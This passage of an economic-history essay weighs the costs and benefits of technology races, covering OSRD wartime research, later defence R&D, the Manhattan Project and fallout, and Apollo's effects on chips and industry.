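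Surprisingly, the gap kept widening for 25 years after the office closed. Gross and Sampat tested the obvious explanations. The growth came from patents that did not cite the wartime inventions, which suggests that later inventors were not building directly on them. Nor did it come mainly from the wartime contractors. Government money often kept flowing to the same places during the Cold War, but the effect was about as large in clusters that received little of it after the war.

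That leaves the advantages of being near other people in the same line of work, which economists call agglomeration. A new company can find experienced staff, suppliers and ideas nearby. Companies new to patenting appeared in the funded clusters, and established ones moved in from other counties and related fields. Inventors cited local work more often. The largest patent holder's share of each cluster's patents fell, so former company towns came to have many firms doing research. Clusters near a leading university grew about twice as much as the others.

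Nearly all the growth was in counties that had been in the top 5 percent for patenting in the 1930s, and most of it was in electrical and electronic technology. In 1980, employment in related electrical industries was about 90 percent higher in places where OSRD had funded research than in places where it had not. However, Gross and Sampat had no pre-war employment figures, so they could not check whether the places had started out alike.

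### Money, organisation and the enemy

In the equation, β measures the effect of receiving more of OSRD's research than another cluster, including the effect of how the office organised that research. These results do not prove that the race with Germany paid off, because all the clusters faced the same enemies, and the year effect absorbs any direct effect of rivalry on the whole country.

The comparison also exaggerates the national benefit if some clusters grew at the expense of others. Suppose two clusters each produce 100 patents a year, and research that yields 30 of those patents moves from one to the other. Their output becomes 70 and 130, which creates a gap of 60 patents without changing the national total. Something like this may have happened, since patenting fell after the war in clusters that had received only a little OSRD money. Gross and Sampat say that they measured a widening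 gap between clusters, which is partly why they also looked at other countries.

In a comparison of the same fields of technology across the United States, Britain and France, American patenting grew over 50 percent more after the war than patenting in the other two countries in the fields that OSRD had funded most heavily. The American gains therefore did not come only from inventive work moving between American counties. The United States pulled ahead even though Britain had invented the magnetron and fought the same enemy for longer. However, France had been occupied and Britain was much poorer after the war, so OSRD may not explain the whole difference. The comparison also doesn't measure how much the world gained, because some of the American lead may have been work that would otherwise have gone to Europe.

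The better argument for the race is that it created the programme. Earlier attempts at large-scale public funding had stalled because scientists wanted independence and taxpayers wanted accountability, and the war forced a compromise. When OSRD closed, the Navy, the new Atomic Energy Commission and the National Institutes of Health took over many of its remaining contracts, and some of its rules on patents and overheads also survived. By contrast, Congress argued for five years over a peacetime science agency before creating the National Science Foundation with a small budget.

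If the United States would have taken another twenty years to fund university research on this scale without the race, the race deserves much of the credit for what followed, but nobody can observe what would have happened. A country only has to learn how to write research contracts once, and one that already has research agencies cannot count their creation as a benefit of its next race. Gross and Sampat hesitate to generalise because today's research system is larger, better developed and spread around the world.

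### Defence research since 1945

Because the war was extraordinary, it helps to look at evidence from later decades as well. That evidence also bears on the old worry that public money merely replaces what companies would have spent anyway, which economists call crowding out. The opposite, crowding in, happens when public research leads companies to spend more of their own money.

Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, studied industries across the OECD's rich countries and individual companies in France. Governments may fund industries that are about to grow anyway, so a simple comparison could mislead. The economists therefore used predicted changes in defence research, reasoning that military budgets depend little on an industry's commercial prospects. They found that a 10 percent rise in public research money for an industry or company increased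 private research spending by 5 to 6 percent, an effect known as crowding in. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2021), citing an earlier version of the paper, reports that each dollar of American defence research led to 52 cents of extra private research.

Moretti and colleagues also found that the extra private research raised productivity, and that companies in the same industry abroad spent more on research too. This supports the spillover argument in one respect, since military funding affected research outside military laboratories. But additional private research also costs money, and its value depends on what it produces.

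The results for the whole American economy are less encouraging. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, identified large changes in the post-war research budgets of five major agencies that did not seem to be responses to the economy. They then tracked total factor productivity, the output that businesses get from a given amount of labour and capital, for fifteen years after each change.

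A 1 percent increase in the government's stock of non-defence research eventually raised business productivity by about 0.2 percent, with the clearest gains after eight to fifteen years. From this and related estimates, Fieldhouse and Mertens calculated returns of 140 to 210 percent. Rough arithmetic shows why the figure is so high. The stock has averaged 3.9 percent of national output, so adding 1 percent to it costs 0.039 percent of output. They estimate that this addition raises output by about 0.06 percent a year, so each dollar added yields about $1.50 a year. Their follow-up, *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (2026), found that returns this high broadly agree with other evidence.

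They found no lasting productivity gain from defence research within fifteen years. In their main estimates, productivity rises between the second and eighth years, but the gain then disappears. Private research followed a similar path. About five years after a defence increase, companies had added up to 85 cents to their own stock of research for each extra dollar in the defence stock, but the companies' stock later fell below where it would otherwise have been. Moretti and colleagues may therefore have measured a real response that does not last, at least in the United States.

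Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest several reasons for the difference. Secrecy slows the spread of military knowledge. Defence money goes mainly to developing particular products, whereas more of the non-defence money goes to basic research, which tends to have wider uses. The benefits of defence research may also take more than fifteen years to appear. The defence estimates are imprecise, so they are weak evidence that the true return is zero. Non-defence research was not free of rivalry either, since the category includes the space agency NASA, but the productivity gain was about the same size without NASA's budgets.

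The OSRD results are consistent with a long delay, because the gap between clusters was still growing in 1970. They also concern patents, which can increase in some places without making the whole economy more productive. OSRD was unusual for a military programme because civilian scientists ran it and universities did much of the work.

Rivalry persuades governments to spend more on research, but if secrecy is the main reason for the low returns, rivalry also reduces what outsiders get from each dollar. Suppose, using invented figures, that a peaceful programme would spend $10 billion and bring outsiders $2 for each dollar, or $20 billion in all. A race that halved the benefit per dollar would need a budget of $20 billion to do outsiders the same good, which is $10 billion more than the peaceful programme. A larger budget therefore does not by itself show that a race produced larger spillovers.

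### Did mobilisation make industry more productive?

A separate claim is that war taught American factories to produce more efficiently. Weapons output soared after Pearl Harbor even though nearly everyone already had a job. In 1940 Roosevelt set a target of 50,000 aircraft for the whole war, which leading economists thought impossible. The aircraft industry built about twice that number in 1944 alone.

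The economic historian Alexander Field disputes the usual conclusion. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, Field calculates that total factor productivity in manufacturing fell by 5.1 percent a year between 1941 and 1945, or almost a fifth in all. Some of the loss was temporary, but productivity still fell by an average of 1.4 percent a year between 1941 and 1948, which left it about 9 percent lower than before the United States entered the war. Field blames the sudden switch to military products and back, the bad habits that shortages encourage, and the loss of supplies to enemy action.

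In *Learning by Necessity* (2023), the economist Ethan Ilzetzki found the opposite in aircraft plants. He used monthly reports that manufacturers had to send to the Army Air Force, covering 61 plants and 83 models. Earlier research had shown that plants became more efficient as they built more aircraft, but the government also gave more orders to plants that were doing well. To separate the two effects, Ilzetzki used changes in military strategy. When the armed forces decided they needed more bombers, for example, bomber plants faced more demand whether or not they were improving. One percent more demand raised productivity in the average plant by about a third of a percent.

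The gains were 60 to 100 percent larger in plants that had already been working close to their limits. Managers there had more to gain from finding better methods. They seem to have replaced nearly handmade production with standard parts and production lines sooner. They also sent more work to outside suppliers and tried harder to keep workers from missing work or quitting. Plants that had built many aircraft under this kind of pressure also patented more in the following decade.

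Field and Ilzetzki can both be right, because they measured different things. A hypothetical car plant makes 100 units of value a day. When it switches to bombers, it at first makes only 50, but two years later its workers have learned to make 80. Productivity on the bomber line has risen by 60 percent, yet the factory is still 20 percent less productive than it was before the war. When peace comes, it has to switch back to cars, and some of what the workers learned about bombers is no longer useful.

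Field's figures are more relevant to manufacturing as a whole, and they are a reason to count lost productivity among the harms of the race. Ilzetzki's results are better evidence about how companies respond to large orders. The aircraft plants were under pressure because a wartime customer wanted more than they could easily make. A peacetime company with more orders than it can easily fill may have the same reason to look for better methods.

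## The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project produced the first atomic bombs, and admirers of technology races often credit it with nuclear power as well. Its leaders believed they were racing Germany, but Germany decided against a full-scale bomb programme in 1942, the year the Americans committed to one.

The project ran from 1942 to 1946 under Army General Leslie Groves. A bomb could use either enriched uranium or plutonium, and nobody knew which the country could produce in time. The Army therefore built plants for both, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and at Hanford in Washington State, while a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapons. The first test took place in July 1945, and in August American aircraft dropped one bomb on Hiroshima and another on Nagasaki. Estimates of the number killed by the end of that year range from about 110,000 to 210,000.

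The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the Manhattan Project's cost at $2.2 billion, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars. The original estimate, for 1942 to 1944, was about $148 million. Annual spending peaked at 0.4 percent of American output, so Chessen and Martell's figure of 0.4 percent a year overstates the average.

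### A race with one runner

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. German chemists had discovered in 1938 that uranium atoms can split. According to HistoryNet, Germany had begun uranium research two years before the United States, and after an Allied raid it quickly repaired a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a material for reactors.

American alarm peaked in mid-1942, according to the historian Wellerstein (2015) in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?* That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before American ones would be ready. Compton had no intelligence reports and assumed that the Germans knew as much as the Americans. They did, but unlike the Americans they had concluded that a bomb would take an immense effort beyond Germany's means, and that nobody else was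 likely to succeed either.

*Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, by Haydn Belfield in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, treats this history as a warning. Belfield dates Germany's decision not to pursue a bomb to June 1942, when the armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the physicists expected one to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The American rush to build a bomb therefore had no German bomb to deter, and it mainly made nuclear weapons arrive sooner. Belfield accepts that scientists were right to push for the American project in 1942, given how little they knew.

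Wellerstein agrees with Belfield about what Germany was doing, but finds no single moment when the Allies learned of it. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German work was going nowhere. Groves answered in January 1944 that the evidence was "indirect and negative" and that he could not accept it as final. In February, the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told a few members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". That month, congressional leaders gave the War Department essentially a "blank check", according to the Congressional Research Service. By June, Stimson was describing the race in the past tense.

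In November 1944 the Alsos team, which followed the Allied armies in search of German nuclear research, found papers in Strasbourg about the German programme. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the team's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, who wrote years later that the papers were "irrefutable" proof that Germany had no atomic weapons. At the time, Wellerstein notes, even Goudsmit wanted confirmation, and Groves was not convinced until the spring of 1945. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos once it was clear that there was no race with Germany. By then the likely target was Japan, which had no serious bomb programme.

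Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project's funding and pace, even after Germany had dropped out of the race. Anything achieved by the haste is therefore evidence of what fear of a rival can do, and better intelligence might have weakened that fear much earlier.

### What came sooner because of the bomb

Ruttan counted nuclear power among the technologies that military money had brought forward. The wartime reactors proved that people could control a chain reaction, and the enrichment plants later supplied fuel for new kinds of reactor. But the wartime reactors were built to make plutonium, and their operators ran them at low temperatures and discarded the heat. A power station needs fuel that lasts a long time at high temperatures. *Nuclear Reactor Development History*, published by What is Nuclear, calls the move to power reactors a "fundamental technological departure". The first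 full-scale American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, started up only in December 1957.

Without the bomb, civil nuclear power could plausibly have arrived ten years later, though nobody can say exactly how long it would have taken. A French group had filed patents on producing energy from uranium in 1939, and some types of reactor run on natural uranium, so enrichment plants were not essential. But few peacetime governments would have spent as much on an untested idea.

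Such a delay could have led to many more deaths. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009 by replacing fossil fuels, including about 76,000 a year from 2000 onwards. If nuclear power had spread in the same way but ten years later, it would have prevented only as many deaths by 2009 as it actually had by 1999, so roughly 760,000 more people might have died. The number might have been smaller, because the oil crises of the 1970s would have given governments a reason to catch up. Even so, avoiding those deaths is probably the largest civilian benefit that anyone can credit to the project.

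The case for medical isotopes as a side benefit is weaker, because doctors were using them before the project began. In the late 1930s John Lawrence treated leukaemia patients in Berkeley with radioactive phosphorus from his brother Ernest's cyclotron, a particle accelerator, and in 1941 doctors in Boston began treating thyroid patients with radioactive iodine. Reactors made isotopes cheap and plentiful, and Oak Ridge sent its first shipment to a cancer hospital in August 1946. The project sped up the supply of isotopes more than the development of treatments, and a modest research reactor could have provided the same supply.

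In computing, the main contribution was the Monte Carlo method, which Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann developed at Los Alamos just after the war. To find out how neutrons spread through a bomb, they simulated many neutrons taking random paths and counted the results. Researchers now use the method in fields as different as finance and radiotherapy. However, it first ran on ENIAC, an electronic computer that the Army had commissioned to calculate artillery tables. Fast computers were coming anyway, so somebody would probably have thought of the method within a few years.

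The project also left behind Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and the Argonne laboratory near Chicago, which became national laboratories and did a great deal of civilian science. At Oak Ridge, Clifford Shull used neutrons from a wartime reactor to work out how atoms are arranged in materials, and later shared a Nobel Prize for it. As with radar, much of the benefit came from keeping skilled people together and continuing to pay them. Governments can do that without a weapons programme, as CERN's founders did, though a decade later.

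### Locked into light water

Military haste may also have made nuclear power worse. Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary water, called light water, to cool the fuel and slow the neutrons. The economist Cowan (1990) argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that light water won because it had a head start, although experts considered it inferior to other designs. The US Navy had chosen it for submarines and paid for its early development. By the time competing designs were ready for the market, utilities and manufacturers had already committed to light water.

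Cowan's argument depends on costs falling with experience. Suppose that each doubling of the number of reactors built cuts the cost of the next by 10 percent. The first light-water reactor costs 100, and the first reactor of a better design would cost 90. If the navy pays for eight light-water reactors, the eighth costs about 73, so a utility that wants the cheapest plant available orders light water. That order makes later light-water reactors cheaper still. By the sixty-fourth reactor, light water costs 53, but the better design would have cost 48 with the same experience, so the buyers end up paying more even though each of them chose sensibly.

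The history fits this pattern in part. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* notes that gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the early years. Admiral Hyman Rickover's team adapted a reactor designed for an aircraft carrier for Shippingport because that was the fastest way to get a civilian station, according to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*

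Companies then rushed to commercialize nuclear power. The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) describes how two manufacturers sold fourteen plants at low fixed prices and lost heavily on them. Those prices led utilities to underestimate what a plant would cost, and they ordered most of the existing American plants before anyone knew what the earliest ones actually cost to build and run. As a result, they could not compare designs properly.

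It is less certain that light water was the wrong choice. Britain built gas-cooled reactors, struggled with delays and high costs, and switched to light water for Sizewell B, which opened in 1995. A supporter of Cowan can answer that light water had received far more development by then, which is the effect in dispute. In any case, the navy made its choice after the war, so any harm from lock-in came from the Cold War race that followed the Manhattan Project.

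### What secrecy stopped and what it did not

*What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) explains that much of the project's secrecy was meant mainly to hide it from Germany. After Germany's defeat, the same secrecy hindered people who wanted to use reactors for other purposes. When naval officers and civilian government employees went to Oak Ridge with official permission in June 1946 to learn about nuclear technology, the information they needed was "scattered and buried in classified files", according to the Naval Submarine League. Congress also passed a law that year that kept private companies from owning reactors and ended most cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. It relaxed the rules in 1954.

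Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, had already given Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed that design. The historian David Holloway estimated that Soviet scientists could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without any spying, so espionage saved them two or three years. Belfield is therefore right that American work sped up the Soviet bomb, but stolen secrets were only part of the reason. After Hiroshima, every government also knew that a bomb was possible.

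Secrecy hindered civilian industry far more than it hindered Fuchs. A spy needs only one good description and a government willing to spend heavily on it, while a civilian industry needs thousands of engineers who can read the research, test it and build on one another's improvements.

### Waste and fallout

Hanford kept making plutonium until the late 1980s. It now holds about 55 million gallons of radioactive and hazardous waste in 177 underground tanks, some of which are probably leaking. GAO's *Hanford Cleanup* reports that finishing the cleanup there would cost between $364 billion and $589 billion, with active work until 2086. Even the lower figure is more than ten times the cost of the entire wartime project, adjusted for inflation. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) estimates that the remaining work at all fifteen active sites will cost more than half a trillion dollars and could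 last until 2122.

Most of this bill comes from four decades of Cold War production and research. Its size also depends on the cleanup method, since GAO finds that setting more of Hanford's less radioactive waste in a kind of concrete, instead of glass, could save up to $210 billion. The wartime share is impossible to separate, but the practice of storing waste in tanks to deal with later began during the war.

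Radioactive fallout from nuclear tests was another externality. The United States tested only one device before Hiroshima, so again the harm came mainly from the later race. *Some Unintended Fallout from Defense Policy* (Meyers, 2021) describes how officials had shelved the idea of testing inside the continental United States except in a national emergency. Then the Soviet Union tested its bomb, and the Korean War tied up the ships and aircraft that served the Pacific test sites. In 1951 the government began exploding bombs in Nevada, while assuring people nearby that there was no danger.

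Estimates of the deaths differ widely because researchers have used different methods. In an official study, the CDC (the American public health agency) and the National Cancer Institute based their estimate on radiation doses. They estimated that tests by all countries from 1951 to 1962 gave the average American an external dose of 1.2 milligray (a unit of absorbed radiation). At a typical risk of 5 percent per 1,000 milligray, that dose would cause fatal cancer in about 6 of every 100,000 people, or about 11,000 in a population of 180 million. This simplified calculation matches the study's own estimate of extra cancer deaths.

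That total leaves out radiation doses from inside the body. Cows ate grass contaminated with radioactive iodine, and people, especially children, consumed it in milk. The CDC's report cites a median estimate of 49,000 thyroid cancers from the Nevada tests, with a range of 11,300 to 212,000. Thyroid cancer is rarely fatal. IEER, a research group that has long criticised the weapons programme, estimates about 17,000 deaths in total, including those from internal doses. The National Academies (2003) reviewed the official study and found that it had used the best available data, though the study calls its estimates crude.

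Meyers started from death records instead. He compared counties before and after heavy fallout with counties that received less, adjusting for weather, income and other differences. Deaths rose where fallout was heavy but road deaths did not, so an unrelated change is less likely to be the cause. One version of the analysis gives about 360,000 extra deaths over ten years, and others range from 91,000 to 280,000.

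These numbers are hard to reconcile with the doses. The average external dose over fifty years was less than Americans receive from natural sources in a single year, and most of the extra deaths in Meyers's results were not from cancer. Either low doses are much more harmful than the usual models assume, or the comparison reflects some other difference between the counties. The official estimate has a firmer basis in medical research, but it could miss diseases that its models leave out.

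Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear testing from decades ago continues to kill and devastate communities* estimates at least two million extra cancer deaths worldwide over time, and a similar number of deaths from heart attacks and strokes. Most of those deaths are still to come, and the total comes from very small risks spread over billions of people, so it is even less certain than the American figures.

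In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. American testing continued underground, and the explosions in Nevada from then until 1992 had about thirty-four times the combined force of the atmospheric tests that Meyers studied. The treaty removed most of the fallout from American tests without ending the arms race. The best feasible alternative to the tests of the 1950s may therefore have been the same arms race with an earlier treaty.

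### Arsenals and close calls

The American nuclear weapons programme cost about $9.4 trillion in 2018 dollars between 1940 and 1996, according to a figure Meyers cites. The Manhattan Project accounts for less than half a percent of that. Much of the rest paid for later rounds of competition, at least one of which also rested on a mistake. In the late 1950s American experts believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, but Belfield recounts that a 1961 intelligence estimate found it had four, compared with about forty American ones. The rush to close this imaginary gap hastened the arrival of weapons that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning.

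Several of those warnings were false. In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on American screens as a large Soviet attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as false on little more than his own judgement.

In January 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented one of them from exploding. The most dangerous period was the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. American ships, unaware that a Soviet submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, dropped practice depth charges to force it to the surface. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the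 crisis at between one in three and even. The world survived all of these incidents, but its survival is weak evidence about how large the risk was.

### The case for the project

In 1942 the project was a sensible precaution. Even a small chance that Hitler would be the only leader with atomic bombs justified spending 0.4 percent of output to prevent it. The scientists could not find out what the German government was doing, and if they had waited until they were certain, it might have been too late.

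This defence weakens as the war goes on. Groves would not disregard the German threat until every doubt about it had been explained away, which was close to asking for proof of a negative. Wellerstein remarks that the uncertainty was convenient for Groves, since it could justify nearly anything. By late 1944 there were options besides stopping. The physicist Niels Bohr had already urged Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet Union about international control before the bomb was ready, and they had refused. Stalin might well have refused too. Gwern argues in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* that the project's leaders should have asked at this point what they would do once they had won, because an American bomb was bound to make other countries want one.

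A separate defence is that the bomb has kept the peace. The great powers have not fought an all-out war with one another since 1945, and many strategists credit nuclear deterrence. Others, such as the political scientist John Mueller, think the memory of two world wars would have been enough without it.

Whether nuclear weapons prevented a major war matters more than all the other benefits and harms of the Manhattan Project. The Second World War killed at least 70 million people. If nuclear weapons prevented a similar war that otherwise had a 10 percent chance of happening, they saved an expected 7 million lives, more than any estimate of deaths from fallout. But if they also created a 2 percent chance of a nuclear war that would kill 350 million people, the expected loss is also 7 million lives. Both probabilities are invented, and there is no good way to measure either from history.

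Even if it were clear whether nuclear weapons deterred war, that would not settle whether rushing to build them was worthwhile. Other countries understood the physics, so someone would probably have built a bomb eventually. If that would otherwise have happened in 1955, the Manhattan Project deserves credit for ten years of deterrence, which may have mattered a great deal while Soviet armies were in central Europe. It is also responsible for Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and for starting the nuclear arms race while Stalin was still alive. This one case cannot show how those ten years would have gone without the bomb, but it does show that a government can fund and finish a crash programme after its supposed rival has given up.

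## The space race and Apollo

The space race began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and ended in July 1969, when American astronauts landed on the Moon. The Soviet Union was competing, unlike Germany in the 1940s. Its leaders secretly approved a Moon landing in 1964 and gave up only after all four test flights of their giant rocket had failed. Apollo is therefore a better example than the Manhattan Project of what a race between two active rivals produces.

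Kantor and Whalley (2023), in *Moonshot*, describe how fast the American side grew. Congress created NASA in 1958, and the agency's annual budget rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966. In the mid-1960s it received over 0.7 percent of American output, and at the peak more than 400,000 people worked on its projects, about nine in ten of them for private contractors. (The figure of 0.4 percent that Chessen and Martell give is for Apollo alone.)

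Rivalry clearly brought in this money. In a recorded meeting in November 1962, President Kennedy told NASA's head, James Webb, that he was "not that interested in space" and that only the contest with the Soviet Union justified the expense. After the landing, NASA's budget shrank to less than half its peak in real terms by the mid-1970s. How much the spending helped people who had nothing to do with space is much less clear.

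### Spin-offs

Teflon and Velcro, often credited to the space programme, are both older than NASA. Corrado, Grassi and Paolillo (2025) give better examples of space technology that other industries adopted, solar cells and memory foam, but these have problems too. Bell Laboratories made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and satellites were an early use for it. Memory foam did come from NASA-funded research, but the aim was a safer aircraft seat, which NASA might have wanted without a race to the Moon.

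NASA's own historians are cautious about claims for spin-offs. NASA publishes a report on its spin-offs every year but "seldom parses its claims very finely", according to its former chief historian, Dick (2015), in *Historical Studies in the Societal Impact of Spaceflight*. One chapter in the book examines the claim that microscopic machines on chips, now a multibillion-dollar industry, originated at NASA. It finds that NASA had worked so closely with Stanford University that the credit is hard to divide. Another chapter, on medical technology, suggests that spin-off products may not be the main way NASA contributes to progress. If so, a list of products could either understate or exaggerate the benefits.

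### Returns per dollar

Supporters of NASA have also cited large returns on its budget. In 1971 the Midwest Research Institute put the benefit at about seven dollars for every dollar of space research. It estimated how much all American research had added to output, then assumed that NASA's research was as productive as the average. The estimate therefore can't show whether research for a Moon landing adds as much to output as other research, which is the point in dispute.

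NASA then hired the forecasting firm Chase Econometrics, which tried to measure the effect directly. Evans (1976) estimated how the country's productivity growth had varied with NASA's research spending and other influences. He put that relationship into a model of the whole economy and simulated a sustained rise in NASA's budget. In the first few years of the simulation, the extra money mostly raised demand. From about the fifth year, better technology also raised what the economy could produce.

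GAO, Congress's auditor, accepted the study as exploratory work in *NASA Report May Overstate the Economic Benefits of Research and Development Spending* (1977), but wanted other kinds of evidence before anyone drew conclusions about NASA's research. The main problem is that the United States had only one space boom. NASA's budget rose steeply in the early 1960s and fell after 1966, while American productivity grew quickly in the 1960s and slowly in the 1970s. Anything else that rose and fell at about the same time would seem to explain productivity just as well.

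Even if Apollo's return was high, the money might have achieved more elsewhere. In *Defining innovatisation*, Cornet, Chavy-Macdonald and Foray (2026) argue that Apollo pursued technical performance and prestige at almost any cost. Under its early contracts, NASA repaid whatever a company spent and added a fixed fee, so the company had little reason to economise. Science came second, and only one astronaut who flew on Apollo was a professional scientist. Cornet and colleagues do not deny that other industries learned from Apollo, but they regard these spillovers as an after-the-fact justification for a programme with a very high opportunity cost.

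### Integrated circuits

The best example of a benefit from the space race is the integrated circuit, or chip, which combines several transistors and their connections on one piece of semiconductor. Before chips, workers soldered each transistor into place by hand, and more complicated equipment had more joints that could fail.

The armed forces wanted to solve this problem but funded the wrong solutions. Andrew Butrica's chapter in Dick's volume describes a Navy scheme for assembling circuits automatically, which cost almost $5 million and relied on vacuum tubes just as transistors were replacing them. The Army then spent $26 million on stacks of tiny components. Meanwhile, engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild worked out how to make integrated circuits. Laws (2019), in *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon*, notes that Fairchild launched its first commercial chip in March 1961, two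 months before Kennedy announced the goal of a Moon landing.

Apollo was an important customer for early integrated circuits. Early in 1962, the MIT laboratory that was designing the spacecraft's computer ordered 100 Fairchild chips at $43.50 each, to "see if they are real". In 1963 the project used 60 percent of all integrated circuits made in the United States. Fairchild struggled to meet the demand until it adopted a method of growing silicon layers that was already used to make transistors, which increased the share of usable chips more than 25-fold. NASA also required rigorous tests and inspections of the suppliers' factories. The computers flew on fourteen missions without a failure.

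Other customers soon wanted more chips than Apollo did. The project needed a total of about a million chips for the two versions of its computer, while the computer maker Burroughs alone planned to buy 20 million of a newer type. By then the leading chip companies had little interest in Apollo's demanding orders, and Philco, a Ford subsidiary, made most of the chips that flew to the Moon.

Missiles were the other large early market for chips. According to Texas Instruments' *Developing the first ICs to orbit Earth* (2021), in 1961 the company was already working on chips for the guidance system of the Minuteman nuclear missile and for an Air Force computer, as well as for NASA. *The Fab visualizations* says that by 1965 Minuteman was the largest single buyer of chips in the country. The market for separate transistors was similarly mixed. By Butrica's figures, purchases in 1963 were $33.0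 million for space, $20.3 million for missiles and $22.8 million for aircraft.

Without a Moon race, chip makers would still have had a large military customer in the Minuteman missile program, so Apollo probably brought cheap chips forward by a year or two at most. Minuteman was part of an arms race, so this reduces the credit due to Apollo more than the credit due to Cold War rivalry.

The chips were also a tiny part of Apollo's cost. The first version of the computer needed nearly 200,000 of them at $20 to $30 each, or about $5 million, while Apollo as a whole cost $25.8 billion. A government that wanted to help the chip industry could have placed the same order without building a rocket. A defender of Apollo can answer that nobody in 1962 knew chips were the technology to back. NASA chose them because it had to fit a computer into two cubic feet, and an official with a budget for promising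 electronics might have picked the Army's stacks instead. This is a good argument for giving engineers a hard problem and the money to solve it, but the problem doesn't have to come from competing with a rival.

### Following the contracts

Kantor and Whalley tested the wider claim that spending on Apollo made American industry more productive. NASA awarded contracts to firms that were already good at what it needed, and those firms might have grown anyway. The economists therefore wanted a measure of spaceflight's requirements that did not depend on NASA's choices.

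Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology. Soviet engineers had to solve the same physical problems as American engineers, but had no reason to design around the strengths of American firms. Kantor and Whalley scored each American patent from before 1958 by how closely its scientific terms matched those in the reports. They combined the scores for each industry in each county, such as electronics in Los Angeles, and labelled the top half as having high space capability. These places were likely to win contracts because of work they had done before NASA existed.

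The economists then compared growth before and after the race began, in more and less capable places, and in space and other industries. The space industries were transportation equipment and electronics, which received 89 percent of the contract money. Suppose, with invented figures, that output in the space industries grows by 60 percent in capable places and 30 percent elsewhere, while output in other industries grows by 20 percent and 15 percent. The capable places lead by 30 points in the space industries and by 5 in the others, and the 25-point difference is the estimated effect of NASA's money.

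The data came from censuses of manufacturing between 1947 and 1992 and covered 86 urban counties and 19 industries. Before 1958, more and less capable places grew at about the same rate, so NASA was not simply spending money in places that were already growing faster.

In the final version of *Moonshot*, published in the *American Economic Review*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) conclude that the programme had "only modest economic effects". In an interview with the American Economic Association (*Technological spillovers*, 2025), they explain that employment, capital and value added (what a firm's work adds to the materials it buys) grew by some 35 to 50 percent in the funded industries, but that other industries in the same county and neighbouring counties did not benefit. The funded firms got bigger without becoming noticeably more productive. The effects were not much larger by the early 1990s,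 although new technologies often take decades to pay off. Kantor's explanation is that Apollo combined existing ideas and sped up their development, but produced little new knowledge.

These results differ sharply from those for the wartime research programme, where the funded clusters were still pulling ahead 25 years after the money stopped. Universities did much of the wartime work, but in 1965 they accounted for only 1.7 percent of the people working for NASA and its contractors. Gross and Sampat also used a different measure, mainly counting patents. Kantor and Whalley found in their 2023 draft that NASA's patents, too, increased more after the race than during it, so Apollo may have led to inventions that did little for local factory output.

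### A multiplier of 1.6 or 0.3

A fiscal multiplier is the extra economic output produced by each additional dollar of government spending. Kantor and Whalley's published estimate for the space race is about 0.3, meaning a dollar of NASA contracts raised local output by about 30 cents. Florida State University, where Kantor works, compares this with 0.6 to 0.8 for ordinary government spending.

In the 2023 draft, the economists estimated a multiplier of about 1.6 and called the effects "meaningful". They also estimated that NASA spent $80 million more, in 1958 dollars, in a space industry with high capability than in the comparison group. A multiplier of 1.6 implies that this money raised output by $128 million. With a multiplier of 0.3, the increase would be only $24 million.

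The public summaries of the final paper do not explain the drop. In the draft, Kantor and Whalley measured the growth in value added, then scaled it up to total output, which includes the materials that firms buy from one another. This step roughly doubled the multiplier, because American manufacturers' total output was roughly twice their value added at the time. Without it, the multiplier would have been about 0.8, which is still well above 0.3, so something else must also have changed.

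In the draft, Kantor and Whalley compared their estimate of 1.6 with a typical local multiplier of 1.8 and concluded that NASA's contracts had worked much like other government purchases. The published figure makes the contracts look less than half as effective as those purchases. In both versions, Apollo stimulated the economy no more than ordinary spending would have. The draft also gave a social return of 77 percent on NASA's contracts, but Kantor and Whalley calculated it from the same output estimates, so it may have changed in the revision and is worth checking before quoting.

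### Benefits the method would miss

Kantor and Whalley studied only manufacturing and only NASA's contractors. They left out universities and NASA's own research centres, which may have done more basic research. They also could not measure gains in other countries or in services such as weather forecasting. In the draft, they therefore described their results as a lower bound.

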